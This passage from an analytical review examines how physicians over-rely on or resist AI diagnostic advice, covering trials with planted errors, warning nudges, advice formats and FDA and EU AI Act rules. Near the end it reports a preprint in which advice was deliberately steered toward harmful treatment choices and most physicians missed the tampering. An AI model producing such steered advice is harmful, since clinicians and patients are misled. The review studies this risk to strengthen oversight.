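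But the trial had no group that worked on the same cases without advice, so it cannot separate automation bias from the benefit of correct advice. A physician who recognised a wrong recommendation and worked out the case herself would still, on average, score lower than a colleague who had received the right answer. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect that benefit rather than automation bias.

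The trial shows that physicians with AI training remain vulnerable to automation bias. It doesn't support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) that the training made no difference, because everyone in the trial had it and untrained physicians might have done worse.

Ashoo also describes a study published in September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. This result is consistent with physicians often not noticing the error, which is a simpler explanation than deference.

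### What happens at a lower error rate

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the advice one group received was wrong, so the trial measures how susceptible physicians are to errors in advice. Expected harm also depends on how often the model is wrong in practice.

The accuracy rule shows how much this matters. Take the clinician from the earlier example, who is right in 70% of cases on her own, accepts 70% of useful corrections and keeps 40% of her right answers when the advice is wrong. Suppose also that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not she is right. The table shows what happens per 100 cases:

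| Model's error rate | Her errors corrected | Her right answers abandoned | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 | 21 | 59.5% |
| 33.3% | 14 | 14 | 70% |
| 10% | 18.9 | 4.2 | 84.7% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row, although in practice it might change with the error rate. The advice lowers her accuracy at an error rate of one half, doesn't change it at one third and raises it by 14.7 points at one tenth. Even with the best of these models, she abandons about four right answers per 100 cases.

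The assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to hers is generous to the model, because some cases are difficult for both.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. On average, explanations therefore raised accuracy by 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), although the researchers call the opposing effects a paradox. With these effects, explanations would lower accuracy on average only if the AI were wrong in more than 56% of cases.

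### How far experience protects

Experienced physicians resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, though the results of two breast imaging studies differ on how large the gap is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had written these ratings themselves and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

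Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found almost complete protection among senior trainees. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional cases, each with a text report of the imaging findings and an estimated risk of cancer. Two radiologists checked every case and agreed on the right answer. Each case had one version with a suitable risk estimate and another with a wrong one, and each of 20 radiology residents saw one version at random. The table shows how often they recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy:

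| Residents and cases | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 1–3, cancers | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Years 4–5, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Years 4–5, cancers | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for suitable ones. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a 1. The early-stage residents also seem to have sometimes taken the right decision from the AI without understanding the case. When the estimate for a cancer was suitable, they recommended the right next step 92% of the time but put the finding in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time.

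Experience protected the residents more than it protected Dratsch's radiologists, possibly because the residents worked from text reports. A text report states the findings, so a resident who knows the scale can see that an irregular mass doesn't fit a low risk. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram has to decide what the findings are, and a suggestion can influence that decision. The wrong estimates also differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easier to recognise.

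The residents' study is small, and each of its figures for cancers is based on only 25 answers. All the advanced residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so it is unclear whether the rotation or the additional years made the difference. The study also had no comparison group without estimates.

### When wrong labels distort a physician's own judgement

Wrong advice can also affect what physicians learn from their patients. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 self-described physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. The participants treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system, which was not a language model, had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups.

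For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. After the last patient, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Experiment and label | Recover with drug | Recover without drug | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
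|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, barely sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, barely sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug about 20 points higher for them. In the second experiment, they also judged that a useless drug had a substantial effect. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the label influenced their treatment decisions.

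The physicians' average rating for the "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, which is the recovery rate among treated patients. They may have reported how often treated patients recovered without considering how many would have recovered without treatment, which would confuse an association with a causal effect. The wording of the scale may have encouraged the mistake, since a physician could reasonably call a drug 70% effective if 70% of her treated patients recover.

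That reading cannot explain why the ratings differed between the two labels, because treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups. The physicians' treatment decisions may explain it. In the first experiment, they withheld a helpful drug from many "barely sensitive" patients, so on average about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would have recovered. A physician who compared the two groups would conclude that the label was right, although her decisions had caused the difference in recovery. Hospital records of such decisions would contain the same pattern, and a program trained on them could learn the false label again.

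In the second experiment, recovery did not depend on treatment, so this explanation fails. But physicians saw about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other. If they counted these recoveries without comparing them with those of untreated patients, the drug would seem to work better in the first group.

Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians had the information they needed to see that the labels were wrong. This is too strong a claim about the difference between the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With so few patients, equal observed recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. A physician who assumed that someone had validated the system could reasonably have kept some belief in it.

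The evidence against the useless drug was stronger. A typical physician in the second experiment saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to make an effect of more than about 23 points unlikely. If the ratings of 47 and 68 were meant as estimates of the drug's effect, they were well above that.

The researchers acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from another source, so they do not show that the labels were persuasive because they came from AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public who saw similar labels without being told that they came from AI.

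Still, the result matters for the proposal that clinicians should catch a model's causal mistakes. A physician who follows a wrong claim about who benefits from a drug will gain biased experience, which may then seem to confirm the claim.

### How often studies test calibration

Few studies examine whether clinicians' trust matches what a system can do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. The review covers all kinds of AI, and 88 of the studies are about diagnosis. Of the 140, 57 measured trust in some way:

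| How researchers measured trust (some used more than one method) | Studies |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as overriding the AI | 17 |
| Calibration, comparing trust or reliance with correctness | 6 |

Only 6 of the 140 studies (about 4%) therefore tested whether trust matched competence. The review also classes 11 studies as showing trust that matched the AI's competence. At least five of these must have reached that conclusion without measuring calibration, for example because accuracy improved. As in the 100-case example, accuracy can improve even when a clinician is poor at recognising wrong advice.

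Ten of the 57 studies reported harmful effects of trust. In some, clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, and in others they dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system. Some clinicians also lost much of their trust after seeing an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

The review classifies the results of 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive. This figure combines accuracy, speed and users' acceptance, and few of the studies followed patients. Of the 26 studies about treatment decisions, four measured patients' outcomes. The choice of outcome mattered in both Penda studies. Experts rated notes more highly when clinicians had AI Consult, but neither study established that these clinicians' patients did better.

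## Measures meant to improve clinicians' reliance

Physicians in these experiments rejected much good advice and accepted much bad advice. A measure that only makes them more suspicious would lead them to accept less bad advice but also to reject more good advice.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in Qazi's earlier trial, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the warning display, which was a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open.

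The nudge had two parts. The first stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it is sometimes wrong. The second rated the particular recommendation with a number and a traffic light. According to the trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each stated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the color:

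- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that level but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show how much each of the nudge's two parts contributed, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the gain. In the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, telling people a program's overall accuracy hardly changed their behavior, but showing them figures that varied from case to case did change it.

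The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, so they do not measure separately whether physicians also became less willing to accept right advice. This matters because in practice most advice is right. The table lists combinations of effects that would produce the same result in the trial. The last column assumes these effects stay the same when errors are rarer.

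| Effect when advice is right | Effect when advice is wrong | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 points | +5.5 points |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| −2 points | +17.2 points | +7.6 points | −0.1 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

A loss of only two points on the cases with correct advice would cancel the benefit. But the light could also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, in which case the benefit in practice would be substantial. The registration includes a planned comparison of the nudge's effect across the three colors, which would help show whether the light helped or hurt when the advice was correct.

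The rating models may also have detected the planted errors more easily than they would detect mistakes a language model made on its own. If ChatGPT misreads a case and the other models misread it the same way, all three may rate its advice highly. Physicians could then trust a wrong answer more than they would have without the light, as people did in Behzad's experiment when the program was wrong but confident.

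### Who gives the first opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having physicians form their own opinion before seeing the model's with having them form it after. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, mark where the two agreed, and list evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues used.

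In the group that consulted the model second, physicians wrote down their answers before they saw its analysis. The study also used these first answers to measure how physicians scored without AI.

| | Without AI | Model second | Model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Model listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses | – | 48% | 3% |

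Clinicians scored higher with AI than without it in both orders. The 3-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Requiring a first answer therefore did not help in this trial and may have done harm, as one would expect when the model is better than the physicians. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract seems to be a median), so a physician who kept her first answer usually scored lower as a result. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show whether a first answer protects physicians from wrong advice.

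In the group that consulted the model second, scores on a four-point scale for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eight of the gains were from zero to full marks, while all but one of the losses were of a single point. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of these changes may have come from a second look at the case. The scores also don't show how many of the 12 losses followed wrong advice.

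Answering first added about a minute per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in that group did not follow the procedure, and without them the difference was 92 seconds.

The last row of the table, from a random sample of 58 cases (29 in each group), shows a problem with the model's second opinion. When GPT-4 received the clinician's answer along with the case, its own list included all three of her diagnoses in about half of the cases, even though it was instructed to disregard her answer. When it answered first, this happened in one case out of 29. Her opinion influenced the model's, as a planted hint would, so its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. Software could avoid this by storing her answer and withholding it from the model until the model has finished its analysis.

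Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped. The comparison is weak because no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4. The new participants also had more experience with generative AI, as 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. They also had to submit every case to the model, whereas physicians in the earlier trial could choose not to use it.

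### Evidence without a verdict

Clinicians cannot accept a system's wrong verdict if it gives none. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists (10 specialists and 6 residents) whether each of 18 spine X-rays showed a fracture. After each first answer, software displayed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two matching the physician's answer and one opposing it. It gave no opinion on the X-ray being judged. The researchers call this frictional AI because it deliberately leaves the physician with work to do.

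Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could be due to chance. The physicians changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 of them for the better. The table compares these changes with those in the CORA study, where physicians saw a definite answer with citations.

| | Similar cases, no verdict | CORA's answer with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 11 of 61 (18%) | 110 of 215 (51%) |
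| Right first answers abandoned | 5 of 227 (2%) | 23 of 521 (4%) |

The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that withholding the verdict prevents some harm but also removes much of the help. If CORA's physicians had corrected only 18% of their errors and abandoned 2% of their right answers, their accuracy would have risen by about 4 points instead of 12.

The review by Ud Din and colleagues counts this study as one of only two in which explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. But the software never gave a verdict, so the study did not test whether physicians could resist a wrong one. The researchers also claim that the system prevented one mistake in every six aided diagnoses, a figure they derive from the specialists' results. Specialists made 180 of the 288 decisions, so even if they made all 11 corrections, they corrected only about one decision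 in 16.

The residents found the similar cases more useful than the specialists did, yet no resident became more accurate. They abandoned 3 right answers in 108 decisions, compared with 2 in 180 for the specialists. The specialists took about 27 minutes for the 18 X-rays, or 90 seconds per X-ray, including the time spent giving both answers and answering the rating questions. The study had no group that read the X-rays only once, so it doesn't show how much of this time the extra step took.

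Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025) tested a more explicit contrast in *From Oracular to Judicial*. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists gave a first answer on 18 difficult X-rays, then saw two heatmaps, one for each of the opposing diagnoses. Experienced readers became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced ones benefited less, possibly because weighing two explanations took too much effort. The evidence is weak because the improvement was barely statistically significant and applies to one subgroup in a small study.

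If the pattern is real, these designs help experienced clinicians more than beginners, who need the help more. In the study of radiology residents by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong estimates misled the early-stage residents but hardly affected the advanced ones. A system that offers only evidence depends on the reader's ability to weigh it, which a beginner may lack.

A language model could argue for and against each likely diagnosis without choosing one. Everett and colleagues' side-by-side view was close to this, but GPT-4 also ranked its diagnoses by likelihood, so physicians could still see which one it considered most likely.

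### Physicians' own judgement, and training

Physicians would need such aids less if they could judge a model by reading its reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians do this. The researchers collected analyses of nine clinical cases from several language models and from physicians of varying expertise. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Thirty-seven physicians then scored and ranked the analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to measure each model's perceived capability.

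Perceived capability rose with a model's scores on medical benchmarks, but by less at higher scores. Physicians may be unable to tell a good model from a very good one, or the benchmarks may reward improvements that make little difference to a clinical analysis. In the second case, the physicians' judgement could be a better guide than the scores. Either way, the result is about how physicians judge whole models and does not show whether they can spot a wrong answer.

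Training could teach physicians where models tend to fail, but we have little evidence of how well it works. The earlier trial with planted errors had no untrained group, so it could not measure the effect of training. The nudge trial likewise required everyone to have at least 10 hours of training. The nudge still raised scores, so the training had left room for improvement.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 second-year medical students who heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, but they gave both sets of answers after the lecture, so the increase measures the effect of the chatbot, not the lecture.

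*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on other research, that physicians may benefit more from language models when they have had AI training or follow a collaborative procedure. Even if this is true, training might only make physicians more willing to accept advice, whether it is correct or incorrect. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups correct and incorrect advice.

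### What US and EU rules require

US law gives software makers a reason to show clinicians how their software reached a recommendation. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. The FDA's final guidance from January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

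The exclusion covers software that supports health professionals' decisions using medical information, but not software that analyses scans or signals from the body. The software must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The FDA interprets this requirement as ruling out software for time-critical decisions, because a physician who has minutes to act on a warning cannot first check the basis for it.

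The review requirement works well for a dose calculator, because the basis for its result is a formula and a few facts about the patient, and a pharmacist can repeat the calculation by hand. With a language model, "the basis" could mean the medical evidence for the recommendation or the process that produced it. A physician can check the evidence by opening the guideline, but she cannot check the process, because a reasoning trace may leave out what drove the answer and no available tool lets her inspect the model's internals during a consultation.

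The evidence a model cites is often enough to check its answer. If a guideline recommends the dose a model suggests for similar patients, the dose is right however the model arrived at it. But evidence for the diagnoses a model lists does not show whether it missed one. If its differential omits pulmonary embolism, every cited passage can support the diagnosis it is cited for and still give the physician no sign of the omission.

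Showing the basis may make some errors more convincing, although the requirement also assumes that it makes errors easier to catch. In the CORA study, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up when they saw support for a wrong one. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in the *Nature Medicine* study of skin disease. A vendor could therefore avoid device regulation by adding a display that increases reliance on wrong advice.

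Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the hospitals and professionals who use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe each system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and override or stop it. It also explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias.

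These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Both sets of rules depend largely on the purpose for which a company offers its software, so they fit a clinical product better than a general chatbot that a physician consults on her own initiative.

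### Whether a reviewing clinician catches the errors

The physicians in the CORA study could see the cited passages, had no patient waiting, and were told to judge whether each passage supported the answer. Yet whenever their final answer was right and went against CORA's advice, they had already chosen it before seeing the sources. In this study, the physicians' own knowledge, rather than the displayed sources, protected them from wrong advice.

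Other experiments found that clinicians often miss errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an imaging study in which clinicians accepted the AI's classification in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Sánchez explains that the study began with ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible. A good clinical product would give many more correct answers before an error. But the FDA's exclusion does not cover software that reads scans, so the imaging results apply only indirectly to the products it exempts.

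Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received advice on written neurological intensive care cases. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made such a choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

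This is a second-hand account of work that has not passed peer review, and deliberate steering is a harsher test than ordinary mistakes. Physicians avoided a harmful decision about half the time, although almost none realised that someone had tampered with the advice. These two results also measure different things, because a physician can reject one bad recommendation without noticing a pattern.

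The regulators' approach can be justified even if clinicians miss some errors. Physicians already consult textbooks and colleagues. Both are sometimes wrong, and the FDA approves neither. Software that lets a physician check its sources resembles a textbook in this respect. Physicians in the CORA study and in Everett's trial became more accurate overall even though they accepted some bad advice, so a long approval process for such tools would also delay a benefit to patients. Some clinicians also reject wrong advice reliably, as the advanced radiology residents did.

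Experiments with written cases may also underestimate how many of a model's errors clinicians catch. A physician at the bedside can examine the patient, ask another question or order a test, and may learn something that was missing from the model's input. But she usually has less time than physicians in these experiments, who in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. The FDA's exception for time-critical decisions covers emergencies, but a physician who is behind schedule in an ordinary clinic may have just as little time to check a source.

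The experiments suggest that a clinician's review is a partial safeguard, and that how well it works depends on her expertise and on how the product presents its advice. A vendor could test this by planting errors in its product's answers and counting how many the intended users catch, with and without the explanations. Neither the FDA's review criterion nor Article 14 specifies what share of errors users must catch.
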